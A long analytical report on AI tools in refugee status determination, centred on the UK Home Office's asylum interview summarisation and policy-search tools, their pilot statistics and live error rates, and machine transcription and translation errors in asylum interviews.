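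The search for similar cases also blurs the line between support and recommendation. As with the Dutch Case Matcher, an officer who sees a screen full of refusals may conclude that refusal is the rule. The program could hide the outcomes until the officer has written down what they believe happened. It would then have to show them, because officers need them to treat like cases alike.

Barale wrote when software was much worse at reading legal texts. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), a study of Canadian decisions, reports that language models can now extract information from such decisions reliably if people test the results. Two models disagreed about the outcome in only one of 555 refugee decisions. But two models can make the same mistake, and finding the outcome in a written ruling is easier than working out what happened from an interview. In 172 of the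 555 decisions, the process could not establish whether the person had applied late, and a search for similar cases can only compare facts that somebody wrote down.

AsyLex, a later dataset of Barale's, contains 59,112 Canadian decisions, and its tasks include predicting outcomes, according to Kinchin. Prediction can be useful for research without being shown to officers. But the same data and methods could also be used to build a tool that recommends decisions, so Barale's restriction depends on what the agency chooses to install.

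### Prediction from past cases

In 2024 Kinchin, who wrote the 2022 proposal with Mougouei, objected that programs that predict outcomes reason in the wrong way. Most of them find patterns linking features of past cases to their outcomes and apply those patterns to a new case, whereas an officer is supposed to look for the best explanation of the evidence. If a woman says the police went to her parents' house, they may have been looking for her, they may have gone because her brother owed money, or she may have invented the visits. The officer has to compare these explanations, including ones that no earlier case contains.

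Kinchin, drawing on the legal scholar Hilary Evans Cameron, adds that the officer often doesn't state their own explanation. If the officer suspects that the woman came for work and is lying, she can't respond unless the officer tells her so.

The officer must also keep considering doubtful evidence until the end. In *Karanakaran* (2000), the English Court of Appeal rejected the practice of discarding each past event that the applicant couldn't prove. Suppose an applicant describes two unrelated incidents, either of which would justify her fear, and the officer gives each a 40 per cent chance of being true. The chance that at least one of them happened is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64 per cent, but an officer who discards everything below 50 per cent would disregard both.

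Kinchin's other objections concern the data. Under refugee law, a decision depends on what may happen to the applicant, but past decisions record what officials concluded about other people. Each outcome also combines the applicant's apparent fear with the objective danger, so a program trained on outcomes would pick up officers' impressions of other applicants' fear. Common types of claim also far outnumber rare ones, so a program trained on thousands of Syrian war cases may be little help in assessing someone whose family is a target in a peaceful region.

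These objections apply even to highly accurate models. An American study by Chen and Eagel, which Kinchin describes, predicted asylum outcomes with 82 per cent accuracy from features that included the judge's background and the weather. *The Judge Variable* (2025) discusses another asylum study, in which institutional data predicted outcomes better than credibility findings and grounds of persecution did. Such models may be learning how judges behave. That is useful for exposing arbitrary decisions, but it is a bad basis for making new ones. Using the models to expose arbitrary decisions is also open to doubt. In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) test three machine-learning methods on the AsyLex decisions and question whether statistics can measure fairness where officials have discretion and the right answers are mostly unknown.

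Kinchin is right about the data but less convincing about reasoning. Kinchin claims that AI finds correlations and does not reason like a lawyer, and extends this claim to generative AI. It describes a random forest well, but today's language models can write out several explanations for the police visits and list the evidence that would distinguish between them. They have no record of what happened to people like the woman after they went home. Officers don't have one either, but their guesses differ, whereas a single model would repeat the same mistake across the whole agency.

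The objection therefore counts heavily against a machine verdict or risk score. It is also a reason for caution with similar-case searches, which can bring old outcomes into a new decision, but it does not apply to a program that checks the interpreter's translation. Kinchin sees promise in a similarly limited design by McGregor Richmond, which would map how the pieces of evidence in a case relate to one another. The map could show where the doubts are and leave the conclusion to the officer.

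### Old doubts and new ones

Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) accepts that asylum decisions are often arbitrary and that AI could in principle make them less so, but warns that models add their own uncertainties. A program may treat people differently because of a neutral-looking detail, such as a postcode, that correlates with race. Language models tend to make up an answer when they should indicate uncertainty. Models that are good at finding risks across a large portfolio are much worse at estimating a small risk to one person.

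The low legal threshold makes this last problem severe. If a one-in-ten risk is enough, a program that reports only the likeliest outcome would return "no persecution" for everyone with a risk between 10 and 50 per cent, all of whom qualify. A program that reports probabilities would have to distinguish an 8 per cent risk from a 12 per cent one. To estimate a risk of about 10 per cent to within two points, statisticians would need to know what happened to around 900 similar people after their return, but states seldom track what happens to anyone they return.

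Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris see an advantage in the fact that a well-made prediction includes a measure of its own uncertainty. In refugee claims, the range will usually be wide. An officer who sees that a claimant's risk could be anywhere from 5 to 40 per cent can no longer pretend to be certain about it.

How the officer uses the wide range depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt. If the applicant does, the range helps her. But Verfassungsblog describes a "culture of disbelief" in which applicants have to dispel the officer's doubts, and in that culture the same range becomes a reason to refuse. Kinchin and Mougouei accept that the idea would need a change in the law, or at least a more generous policy on doubt. The ranges would also have to reflect the real uncertainty, which nobody can check without the missing outcomes.

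Verfassungsblog suggests AI tools that look for translation errors, point out weak or outdated country sources, and help applicants' lawyers find similar cases. It also proposes software that sets out an explanation for each possible outcome, so that the officer has to reconsider their choice. In the protest case, this could bring the officer's unspoken theory into the open, as Kinchin wants, as long as the officer then puts it to the woman.

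One proposal, an alert when an officer refuses several claims in a row, needs care because it would produce many false alarms. If an officer rightly refuses half of all claims, any five consecutive decisions have about a 1 in 32 chance of all being refusals, and an officer makes many decisions in a year. Officers might learn to ignore the alerts, or grant a weak claim to stop them.

The essay's argument is mainly against letting a machine estimate the risk. It also gives some reason to distrust machine-written country information, because an invented arrest or amnesty could decide the woman's case. But an officer can catch such an invention by opening the source.

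### What a machine cannot see in the applicant

Amoroso (2024), in *Intelligent Borders*, grants that machines may become more precise than people at assessing objective danger, but objects that they can't assess fear. Amoroso thinks an official can understand fear only by building a relationship with the applicant. This is also a reply to Kinchin and Mougouei. When the facts are uncertain or the applicant presents them inconsistently, an officer who notices how frightened she is may infer a danger that the documents don't show, which a purely objective test wouldn't allow.

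An officer's flexibility can also lead to misjudgements. In the protest case, the officer saw the woman smile and decided that she was lying. Kinchin and Mougouei note that trauma can make people laugh nervously, and that in many cultures lowering the eyes is a sign of respect. Demeanour is a poor guide to honesty, so "looking into the eyes of the applicant", in Amoroso's phrase, is a weak method.

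The argument is stronger if the relationship affects what the applicant says rather than how she looks. A patient officer can notice that she stops whenever her brother comes up, offer a break and return to the subject later. Even this doesn't always require two people in a room. Kinchin and Mougouei cite a 2018 criminal-justice study in which people recalled events better when they and the interviewer appeared as avatars than when they met face to face. However, the study did not involve asylum seekers, and it tested a virtual setting, not an automated interviewer.

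Amoroso's objection applies to machine verdicts, and even more to software that claims to detect fear. It hardly applies to a country-information search, which doesn't depend on understanding how the woman feels. Whether it applies to help with the record is less clear. An essay from the Heinrich Böll Foundation argues that trauma appears in fragments and ambiguities, and that a polished summary of an interview can obscure them. In the protest case, a summary might turn a halting account of two days in a cell into one smooth sentence. It would probably leave out the smile as well. That omission could help her if a second officer decides from the file, but the officer would also miss the long pause before she answered and would have no reason to ask about it.

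## Britain's AI summaries of asylum interviews

On 27 April 2026 the Home Office made a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation available to all its asylum officers. It uses a language model to summarise the applicant's interview for the officer who decides the claim. Like the program Barale proposed, it organises material and recommends nothing. But Barale wanted people to review summaries very carefully, while the Home Office mainly wants officers to save time. Since July 2025, all officers have also had access to Asylum Policy Search, which answers their questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Unlike any of the proposals, both tools have been used in real asylum cases.

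### From transcript to summary

The summarisation tool passes the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, to a large language model with a set of instructions called a prompt. The model, a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, then writes a short summary for the officer. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the aim is to reduce the mental effort of reading and help officers get to know a case, or return to one, more quickly. British officers usually decide claims they heard themselves, so the summary serves as a reminder, but an officer who decides from the file may read it before any other account of the claim.

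The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses "a Large Language Model". *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights group that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, published the paper after a six-month investigation. Its earlier paper, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), named GPT-4, so the pilot may have used a different model from the one now in service.

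The Home Office has refused to release the prompt. It says the tool "does not learn and change based on user interaction". Open Rights Group calls this claim unverified, and points out that Microsoft replaces model versions and that staff can rewrite the prompt. These updates can change the tool even if it learns nothing from its users, so an error rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

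Because the model writes new text, it can omit, merge or reword what the applicant said. In the invented protest case, a summary might read, "The claimant states that police detained her after a protest and later visited her family." This is accurate, but it leaves out that the detention lasted two days and that the police went to her parents' house twice. The second visit is among the best evidence that the police are still looking for her. The summary would also repeat any mistake in the transcript.

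Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, set out the official rules in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), one of several written answers he gave to MPs under that heading. He said it was "not possible" for officers to use the tool to decide a claim. This is true in the sense that the software doesn't issue decisions, but an officer could still read only the summary and write a decision from it. A separate rule forbids this by requiring officers to read all the evidence and case notes specific to the applicant before they decide.

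*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, objects that officers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. But an officer who reads the whole transcript will notice many errors in the summary without looking for them, and will learn about the second police visit even if the summary omits it. An omission therefore does limited harm if officers follow the rule to read the transcript, but if they don't, the summary determines what they know about the claim.

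### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tried out each tool in two asylum offices, which it chose because they were available. Some officers in each office used the tool and others worked without it, and all of them logged their own cases. The evaluation gives these figures:

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| When | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
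| Officers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Logged cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Logged cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23-minute saving cut the time officers spent reviewing transcripts by 32 per cent, which implies an average of about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. These times come from the officers' own logs, and the Home Office doesn't say it assigned officers to the two groups at random. If keener or faster officers ended up with the tool, part of the saving came from them rather than the summaries. Some officers said in interviews that they saved little time, because the summaries lacked references showing where each point appeared in the transcript. The designers had left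 these out to keep the pilot technically simple.

Technical specialists read every summary before an officer could use it. They removed the 9 per cent they judged to be inaccurate or missing information, and officers handled those cases in the usual way. The evaluation doesn't give the number removed, but it would be about 33 if the 334 logged cases were the ones left after this check.

The evaluation doesn't report how long the specialists spent checking summaries. To find out whether a summary has left out something important, a specialist has to read the transcript. If that takes more than 23 minutes, checking a summary takes more staff time than the summary saves. The Home Office therefore probably can't keep both the specialist checks, the pilot's main safeguard, and the time savings, its main benefit.

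The survey results come from only 26 of the 60 officers who had the tool in the first phase. In the second phase only 6 of 45 replied, and the Home Office left their answers out. Of the 26, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. Six of them (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the information it contained. Even if the 26 were typical, the share of all users with doubts could be anywhere from about 11 to 42 per cent.

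Both sides have since read too much into these six people's doubts. Alsherif and Deen write that 23 per cent of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the outputs. A week before the rollout, Norris answered an MP's question about error rates with both the 9 per cent and the 23 per cent figures. But doubt does not measure error, and officers who doubt a summary may be the most likely to check it.

### Could the pilot have detected worse decisions?

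Checkers scored a sample of decisions from both groups to see whether the tool affected quality. They upheld, or "sustained", a similar proportion of decisions made with and without the tool. The evaluation opens with the cautious finding that the tools "did not appear to" affect quality, but concludes more firmly that the summarisation tool "did not impact on decision quality".

The pilot can't support the second version, because its officers never received the summaries that specialists had found to be flawed. It tested a language model combined with specialist checks, which officers today work without. Good results with vetted summaries are little evidence of what happens when an officer reads one of the flawed 9 per cent.

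The numbers were also too small. Suppose that checkers had scored every logged case, and that 54 per cent of decisions were satisfactory without the tool, which is the rate the inspectors later calculated for British officers. The smallest difference that the comparison would reliably detect is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √[0.54 × 0.46 × (1/334 + 1/95)] ≈ 0.16.

The square root measures how far two groups of this size typically differ by chance. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to one in twenty, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at four in five. The smallest difference the pilot could detect at those odds is 16 percentage points. The satisfactory rate could have fallen from 54 per cent to the low forties, and the pilot would probably not have detected the drop. The same calculation for the policy search gives 13 points.

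The checkers looked at only some of the cases, and the Home Office doesn't say how many. If they checked 50 decisions from each group, the smallest detectable difference would be 28 points. The comparison group also had only 15 officers in each phase, so one unusually good or bad officer could have noticeably shifted its score.

"Sustained" may mean only that the checkers thought the outcome was right. British checkers rate about 6 per cent of decisions as probably wrong. With every logged case scored, the pilot could have reliably detected a rise in that share only if it reached about 17 per cent.

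Any real harm is likely to be much smaller. Suppose 9 per cent of summaries are flawed, officers miss half of the flaws, and a fifth of the missed flaws lead to a wrong decision. The tool would then cause about 90 wrong decisions in every 10,000. To detect that by comparing quality scores, the Home Office would need nearly 12,000 scored decisions in each group, or almost eight years of its routine checks.

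A smaller, more direct test would be to give officers closed cases with flawed summaries and count how many flaws they notice. The summaries the specialists removed would have been good material for this.

Two other findings in the evaluation are reassuring, but neither can easily show whether omissions from the summary caused errors. The checkers never gave the tool as a reason for failing a decision. However, a checker who sees that a decision ignores the second police visit can't easily tell whether the officer overlooked it in the transcript or never read that far because the summary left it out. In interviews after the second phase, none of the 11 officers felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but an officer who missed a fact because the summary omitted it wouldn't know they had missed it.

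The Home Office acknowledged some of these limits. It described the pilots as small, warned that the offices might not be typical, and recommended a full evaluation after deployment. It also compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but had too few cases to do the same for every group. Norris told MPs that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. The methods were reasonable for finding out whether officers liked the tool and whether it seemed to save time, but they could not show that it was safe.

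### What specialists found after the rollout

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), an article in an AI newsletter, reports some results from live use, disclosed through freedom-of-information requests, and quotes the marking rules. In the first months after the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45 (22 per cent); the other 19 are unexplained. Summaries that fail, or that a specialist flags, go to a second review. Of 56 summaries reviewed a second time, 30 failed.

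The second review makes the 22 per cent figure less certain. If all 45 failures were among the 56, the second reviewers did not confirm at least 15 of them. Specialists may therefore disagree about summaries, as they seem to about officers' decisions. If only the 30 summaries that failed at the second stage are counted, the failure rate for the whole sample is 15 per cent. Open Rights Group gives both rates, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the Electronic Immigration Network's news summary of the group's full report.

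A specialist can fail a summary only if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency with the interview. Relevance, another of the marking form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low score for relevance cannot fail a summary.

The summary of the woman's interview omits the second visit but would probably pass, because it contradicts nothing in the transcript and an officer could learn from it what the claim is about. A summary that omitted the protest altogether would presumably fail as an orientation aid, so the rules do cover some omissions. But many asylum claims depend on a detail, and a summary can lack that detail and still orient the officer.

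This is one reason the 22 per cent can't be compared directly with the pilot's 9 per cent, as Open Rights Group does when it reports that errors are now more common. Missing information was a ground for removing a summary in the pilot, but in live use it counts only if it makes the summary useless for orientation, which would make the live figure lower. Specialists can also now fail an accurate summary for being unhelpful, which would make the live figure higher.

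The samples differ too. Specialists in the pilot read every summary in two offices, whereas the live figure comes from a sample of 203 summaries from across the country. The model and prompt may also have changed. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from a worse tool, harder cases or a different marking form. The Home Office could settle this by having specialists mark the old summaries on the new form.

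Neither figure shows how often a person would do better. Officers also overlook facts when they take notes, and checkers found fault with nearly half of officers' decisions. A fair comparison would have experienced officers summarise the same transcripts as the tool, and specialists mark both sets without knowing which was which. If people failed 20 per cent of the time on the same form, critics would need an objection to the tool other than its error rate.

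Open Rights Group stresses how few summaries the specialists checked. It estimates that the 203 were about 0.3 per cent of all those produced between April and July 2026, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month, or roughly 70,000 over four months. But the tool was in service for only about three of those months, and not every case will have produced a summary, so the true share is probably higher. Even if officers had received as few as 20,000 summaries, it would still be only 1 per cent.

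The small share of summaries checked hardly affects the precision of the estimated error rate. A random sample of 203 gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. A more serious problem is that the Home Office hasn't published how it chose the sample. The small share does matter for protecting applicants, because officers receive nearly all summaries unchecked. When an MP asked how the department would stop inaccurate summaries from reaching officers, Norris replied that officers must read all the evidence.

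Officers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which Illingworth found had received seven reports in four months. If even 15 per cent of summaries are unfit for use, officers must have come across thousands of them. Illingworth takes the seven reports as a sign that people rarely use such channels. Officers may also consider most of the flaws too minor to report, or not notice them. The last possibility is the most worrying, but the number of reports doesn't show which explanation is correct.

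### Do officers still read the transcript?

Ministers argue that the summary helps officers find their way around a claim, and that officers still read everything afterwards. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so time is saved only "to the extent that the summary replaces the record".

Finishing faster with a summary may mean that officers skipped parts of the transcript, but it doesn't prove it, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything. An officer who reads about 240 words a minute would need 33 minutes to read an 8,000-word transcript once. The pilot's average of 49 minutes with a summary would leave time for that, but less time for rereading difficult passages. At the same speed, a 50-page transcript with 250 words on each page would take 52 minutes to read once, so an officer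 who finished in 49 would have skipped something.

The pilot recorded how long officers took but not what they read. The Home Office could find out by logging which transcript pages officers open, and for how long, with and without the tool. Until it does, ministers are relying on a rule, while critics are making a plausible guess about how busy people behave.

Conditions in the asylum offices support the critics. In a July 2025 survey by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, 84 per cent of officers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, 2 per cent said quality, and the rest said both or were undecided. In the same survey, 86 per cent disagreed that their targets were at the right level. The Home Office had raised productivity targets that month. An officer who is behind on a target and has a plausible one-page summary of the claim has a strong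 reason not to read 50 pages.

The Home Office's main check on this is its routine scoring of decisions, which aims to cover 2 per cent of them. A checker asks whether the officer considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim. This can catch an officer who ignored a document, but the checkers don't score the summary itself, and they could miss an officer who skimmed the transcript and wrote a decision that sounds complete.

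Even an officer who follows the rule may read the transcript mainly to confirm what the summary led them to expect. Open Rights Group cites research suggesting that people accept a machine's advice more readily when it agrees with what they already believe. Officers could instead read the transcript first, note the main facts, and then open the summary to see whether they missed anything. That would be closer to hybrid intelligence, because officers could find omissions in the summary and use it to find their own, but it would save little or no time.

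The summaries save a modest amount of time in any case. Saving 23 minutes on each of 10,000 decisions would come to about 3,800 hours, or roughly what two and a half officers work in a year. Hundreds of officers leave each year, and keeping a few more of them would provide as much working time as the summaries save, without adding a new source of error.

Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have sped up decisions. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the group found that from April 2026 officers made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent.

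These figures don't show that the tools slowed officers down. The number of cases waiting for a decision fell by 40 per cent between the end of 2023 and October 2025, so officers had fewer claims to decide. Staffing and the mix of claims may also have changed. But a tool that saves 23 minutes was unlikely to shorten the wait between interview and decision much, because nobody is working on the case for most of that time. Ministers would need better evidence than the pilot to present the tool as a way to clear the backlog.

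### Policy search, Copilot and ChatGPT

Asylum Policy Search answers questions that officers type, such as whether police in a certain country pursue people who merely attended a protest. It finds relevant passages in the Home Office's country policy notes and writes an answer, normally with references. The evaluation says that officers still need to open the full note. They can use a reference to go straight to the relevant passage, but they have to read the whole transcript to find an omission in an interview summary.

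Officers in the pilot mostly thought the tool worked. They reported that it gave enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, and 79 per cent of survey respondents were confident that it represented the notes accurately. About 12 of the 37 minutes it saved came before the interview, when officers can still use what they learn to ask better questions. For example, an officer who reads that police in that country often return to the family home could ask the woman about visits she hadn't thought to mention. The evaluation doesn't show whether officers used the tool this way.

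Open Rights Group objects that the tool produces summaries of country notes that are already summaries, and that the Home Office is slow to update the notes. It adds that the tool draws almost entirely on the Home Office's own documents. This restriction lets officers know where an answer came from and keeps out propaganda from unknown websites. But if a note is out of date, the tool will repeat its mistakes, and an officer who checks the note will find the same mistakes there. Most survey respondents wanted further development, such as more sources. The Home Office replied that it had limited the tool deliberately, to keep officers from relying on it too much.

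Oversight has weakened since the rollout. In April 2026 Norris told MPs that specialists were still testing the search tool with the team that writes the country notes. By August, Norris's successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing was over, the Electronic Immigration Network reports. The tool also has no standard operating procedure. Norris said officers received comprehensive training on it and a compulsory general course called "AI for all", but Open Rights Group found that ministers' letters and freedom-of-information responses gave conflicting accounts of the training.

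The independent inspectors found that the search tool had reached every asylum office by July 2025, but that its effectiveness and reliability varied. In their survey, 95 of 252 officers had used it, and only six had used the summarisation tool, which was not yet in general use. Among officers who gave an opinion on AI tools in general, about half agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant, and 15 per cent disagreed. Forty per cent thought the tools had helped productivity, and 28 per cent thought they hadn't. These results are only a rough guide because some of the officers had never used an AI tool, but they are less favourable than the pilot's.

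Inspectors also found that some officers had not heard of the search tool. Managers said this was because the Home Office was introducing Microsoft's Copilot, a general AI assistant, to staff at about the same time. Officers are not allowed to use Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, but the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration found evidence that officers had used Copilot and ChatGPT improperly in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

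The report doesn't say how many there were. In the survey, 38 officers (15 per cent) said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Some of those uses may have been permitted, so this isn't a count of rule-breaking, but it does suggest that a ban alone won't keep general chatbots out of asylum work. One argument for official tools is that officers under pressure will use AI anyway, so it is better for them to use software the Home Office can test and monitor. That argument would be stronger if the Home Office did more testing and monitoring.

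*Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026), a report on the Moroccan news site Bladi, describes a woman who said she had fled a forced marriage. The Home Office refused asylum to her and her child based on a supposed official note which said that they could safely return to Morocco. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. Language models are known for inventing references, but a careless officer could also have cited a document that didn't exist, and the judge's finding doesn't establish which happened. In either case, anyone who tried to open the note before the refusal was sent would have discovered the problem.

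### What applicants know about it

The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it uses these tools on their claims, and it didn't tell them during the pilot. Illingworth quotes Turley, who wrote in August 2026 that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used". Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see or correct the summary.

The public can't find out much more. Neither tool is on the government's register of algorithms its departments use, although the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have registered tools that summarise documents. The Home Office says it is completing its entries retrospectively. In 2025 it said that it had assessed the effects of both tools on equality and that they complied with the law. A year later another minister said in a written answer, *Asylum* (Tapp, 2026), that the department was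 updating these assessments and intended to publish them after the rollout. They were still unpublished in October. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concludes that the department's use of the tools is probably unlawful.

Without these documents, outsiders can't tell whether the errors fall evenly. Open Rights Group notes that the Home Office hasn't broken down the pilot's 9 per cent figure by nationality, language or case complexity. The group suspects that the model does worse with people whose first language isn't English, but offers no measurements. The model works from an English transcript, so any such effect would depend partly on how the interpreter phrased the answers. Specialists have already marked 203 summaries, and the Home Office could start by breaking those results down by nationality and interview language, although most groups would be very small.

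Appeals give refused applicants some protection, although about a third never appeal. The woman or her lawyer could compare the refusal letter with the interview record and point out that the officer ignored the second police visit. A judge could then take the visit into account. But she could not tell that the omission began with the summary, so the Home Office would learn nothing about the tool from her appeal.

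The Home Office could send applicants the summary with the interview record and ask them to point out anything important that is missing. This would take time, and many applicants would need a translation or a lawyer's help to do it. Some would add new claims, which the officer would have to assess. But the woman knows that the police came twice, so she would notice the omission more reliably than a specialist would.

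## Machine transcription and translation of the interview

An applicant's words have usually been translated into the officer's language and written down before an officer or a summarising program reads the transcript. In most interviews an interpreter translates and the officer types what is said, but software can now attempt both tasks.

### From her words to the file

Speech recognition software cuts sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second, and a neural network estimates which words most probably produced them. It uses the neighbouring words as well as the sound, which helps it choose between "they held me" and "they helped me" when someone mumbles. Translation software writes a sentence in the new language word by word, picking each word by its probability given the original and the words already written. Because both kinds of program choose probable words, their mistakes tend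 to read as smoothly as the correct sentences around them. An officer who misses a word can leave a gap or ask the applicant to repeat it, but the software usually fills in a likely word.

Interpreters guess too, but they can stop and ask whether "they" means the police or the neighbours. An officer who types notes records only what seems relevant and spends much of the interview looking at a keyboard. Machine transcription has an advantage here. The Ministry of Justice reports that it cut the time staff spent taking notes by 75 per cent in a British probation pilot, though probation officers rarely work through an interpreter.

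In asylum interviews, transcription software normally handles only half of the conversation. According to the *Practical Guide on the Audio Recording of Personal Interviews* (2025) from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), the software should recognise the official language, which the interviewer and the interpreter speak. The applicant's own words are on the recording but not in the transcript. In the invented protest case, where the interpreter mistranslated "held" as "charged", even flawless software would therefore write "charged".

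### Where governments use it

Italy has gone furthest, at least on paper. A 2017 law requires the commissions that hear claims to video-record interviews and transcribe them in Italian with speech recognition. The interior ministry procured a system called S.I.N.D.A.C.A. the following year. According to Ozkul, the text appears in a Word document and the officer corrects it during the interview. The file keeps the machine's original text, the officer's version and the recording, so a reviewer can see what the officer changed.

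Few applicants seem to have benefited from this design. The Italian edition of *Regular procedure* (updated September 2026) reports, based on the experience of the immigration lawyers' association ASGI, that many commissions received the equipment in 2021 but most were still not using it at the end of 2025. National guidelines issued in March 2026 again specify S.I.N.D.A.C.A. as the tool to use.

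Other European governments have mostly been testing such tools. Norway tried similar software but had decided by 2022 not to proceed because the software could not transcribe applicants' languages satisfactorily. None of the 21 states that replied to the European Migration Network's *Use of real-time speech translating devices in the asylum process* (2023) reported using live speech translation in asylum procedures, although Czech police were testing devices. France's 2024–2026 project on interpreting and new technology, which has a €21 million EU grant, includes tests of AI tools, according to the EUAA. In Britain, the minister said the Home Office was "exploring the technology landscape" for translation and transcription, as reported in PublicTechnology's *Home Office explores AI tools to target asylum backlog* (2025).

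The EUAA wants governments to move faster, and its *Call for Expression of Interest Tech4Asylum 2026* (2026) invited companies to show their products to asylum authorities in Malta on 2 December 2026. The agency argues that interpreters are scarce, deadlines have shortened, and new EU rules require officers to record every personal interview, which someone may then have to transcribe. Its five criteria for choosing products include relevance, practicality and clarity, but none requires a measured error rate in any language that applicants speak.

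In the United States, the documented uses of machine translation are mostly outside the main interview. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) cites a 2019 report that immigration officers had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting applicants' social media. Border officers also have an app, CBP Translate, built on Google's software, according to *Faulty translations jeopardize asylum applications*. Large translation contractors that work for the immigration agencies advertise machine translation, but the agencies may not buy that service from them. People helping applicants use such software too, so a bad translation on file didn't necessarily come from the government.

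### What "95 per cent accurate" means

Engineers usually score a transcript by its word error rate,

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the software replaced, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number people actually spoke. The company that built the Italian system advertises accuracy of at least 95 per cent. If that means a word error rate of 5 per cent, an 8,000-word interview would contain about 400 errors. Many would be harmless, such as a missing "um". But the measure gives every word the same weight, so if the software drops "not" from "the police did not come back", that also counts as one error.

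The figure is the vendor's own, and it may not hold for the voices in an asylum interview. Much of the official language in the recording comes from interpreters, many of whom learned it as adults. The EUAA tells governments to choose software that copes with accents, but its examples are dialects and regional accents, not foreign ones. Accent can greatly affect accuracy. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five American companies' systems got an average of 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Those systems are now old, and the speakers were not asylum applicants, but the result shows how an average can hide poor accuracy for one group.

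In a study published in 2024, Koenecke and another team tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. In about 1 per cent of audio clips, the software added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. This happened more often when the speaker paused for longer, and over a third of the additions were harmful, for example because they described violence. The speakers were people with and without a language disorder, not refugees, and newer versions may make fewer such errors. But applicants who describe torture also pause, and a false sentence about violence would seem plausible in their transcripts.

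A person who corrects the draft can remove such errors. Simonotti, Pannitto and colleagues (2026), in *Is Semi-Automatic Transcription Useful in Corpus Creation?*, had 11 people transcribe the same Italian conversations with and without a machine draft, and concluded that the draft can speed up the work without lowering its quality. Those transcribers were making a research corpus and only had to get the words right, but an Italian asylum officer is supposed to correct the text while listening, thinking and asking the next question.

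Critics of machine translation most often cite a figure of 40 per cent, which is much weaker evidence than it seems. In the Taipei Times (2023), a translator at Respond Crisis Translation, a network that helps asylum seekers, estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40 per cent of the Afghan cases he had worked on. In Rest of World, a member of the same network expected at least 40 per cent of decisions to be wrong if people relied on machines. The first figure is an estimate from one person's caseload, which may contain more than its share of bad translations, and the second is a prediction, so neither comes from a test of machine translation.

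The network's examples are more useful than its percentages. Its translators found that software failed on some Dari words for relatives and on military ranks, which can decide a former soldier's claim. The Japan Times (2023) also reports wrong time frames and people's names translated as months. These errors occurred partly because companies had little text in these languages to train their software on. Futurism noted that Google Translate did not list Dari in 2023. Google has since added the language, and translation models have improved greatly, so these failures can guide what to test but don't show how often today's software fails.

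A test of machine transcription and translation would use recordings of real interviews in languages such as Dari, Pashto and Tigrinya, with the applicants' consent. It would separately count errors that change who did something, when, how many times, or whether it happened. Interpreters should take the same test.

### How one letter becomes a contradiction

Rest of World describes an Afghan woman who told American officials in her first interviews that she went through a certain event alone. Her written application seemed to say that other people were with her, and a judge refused her claim because of the difference. A translator who later compared the documents found that translation software had changed "I" to "we". Rest of World says the woman spoke Pashto, but a translator in OPB's *Lost in Translation* tells what may be the same story about Dari. Both accounts come from translators,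 who have an interest in the matter, but the mistake is easy to make.

Suppose the woman in the protest case speaks Dari. Dari speakers usually leave out the pronoun because the verb ending shows who acted. *Raftam* means "I went" and *raftem* means "we went", and in writing they differ by one letter. In her statement, she uses *raftam* to write that she went home when the police let her out. The software mistakes the word for *raftem* and translates it as "we went home". At the interview she says she left the police station alone, which now seems to contradict her statement.

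Her statement also dates the protest to 15 Jadi 1401 in the Afghan calendar, which is 5 January 2023. To convert an Afghan year, people usually add 621, but from January until the Afghan new year in March they have to add 622. A program that always adds 621 puts the protest in January 2022. The officer finds no protest in that month in the country information.

The officer now has two apparent contradictions, one about who was with the applicant and one about when it happened. If the officer asks who went home with her, she will say "nobody", which may sound as if she is taking back part of her written statement. A refusal letter could truthfully say that her accounts differ on central points, although she has said the same thing each time.

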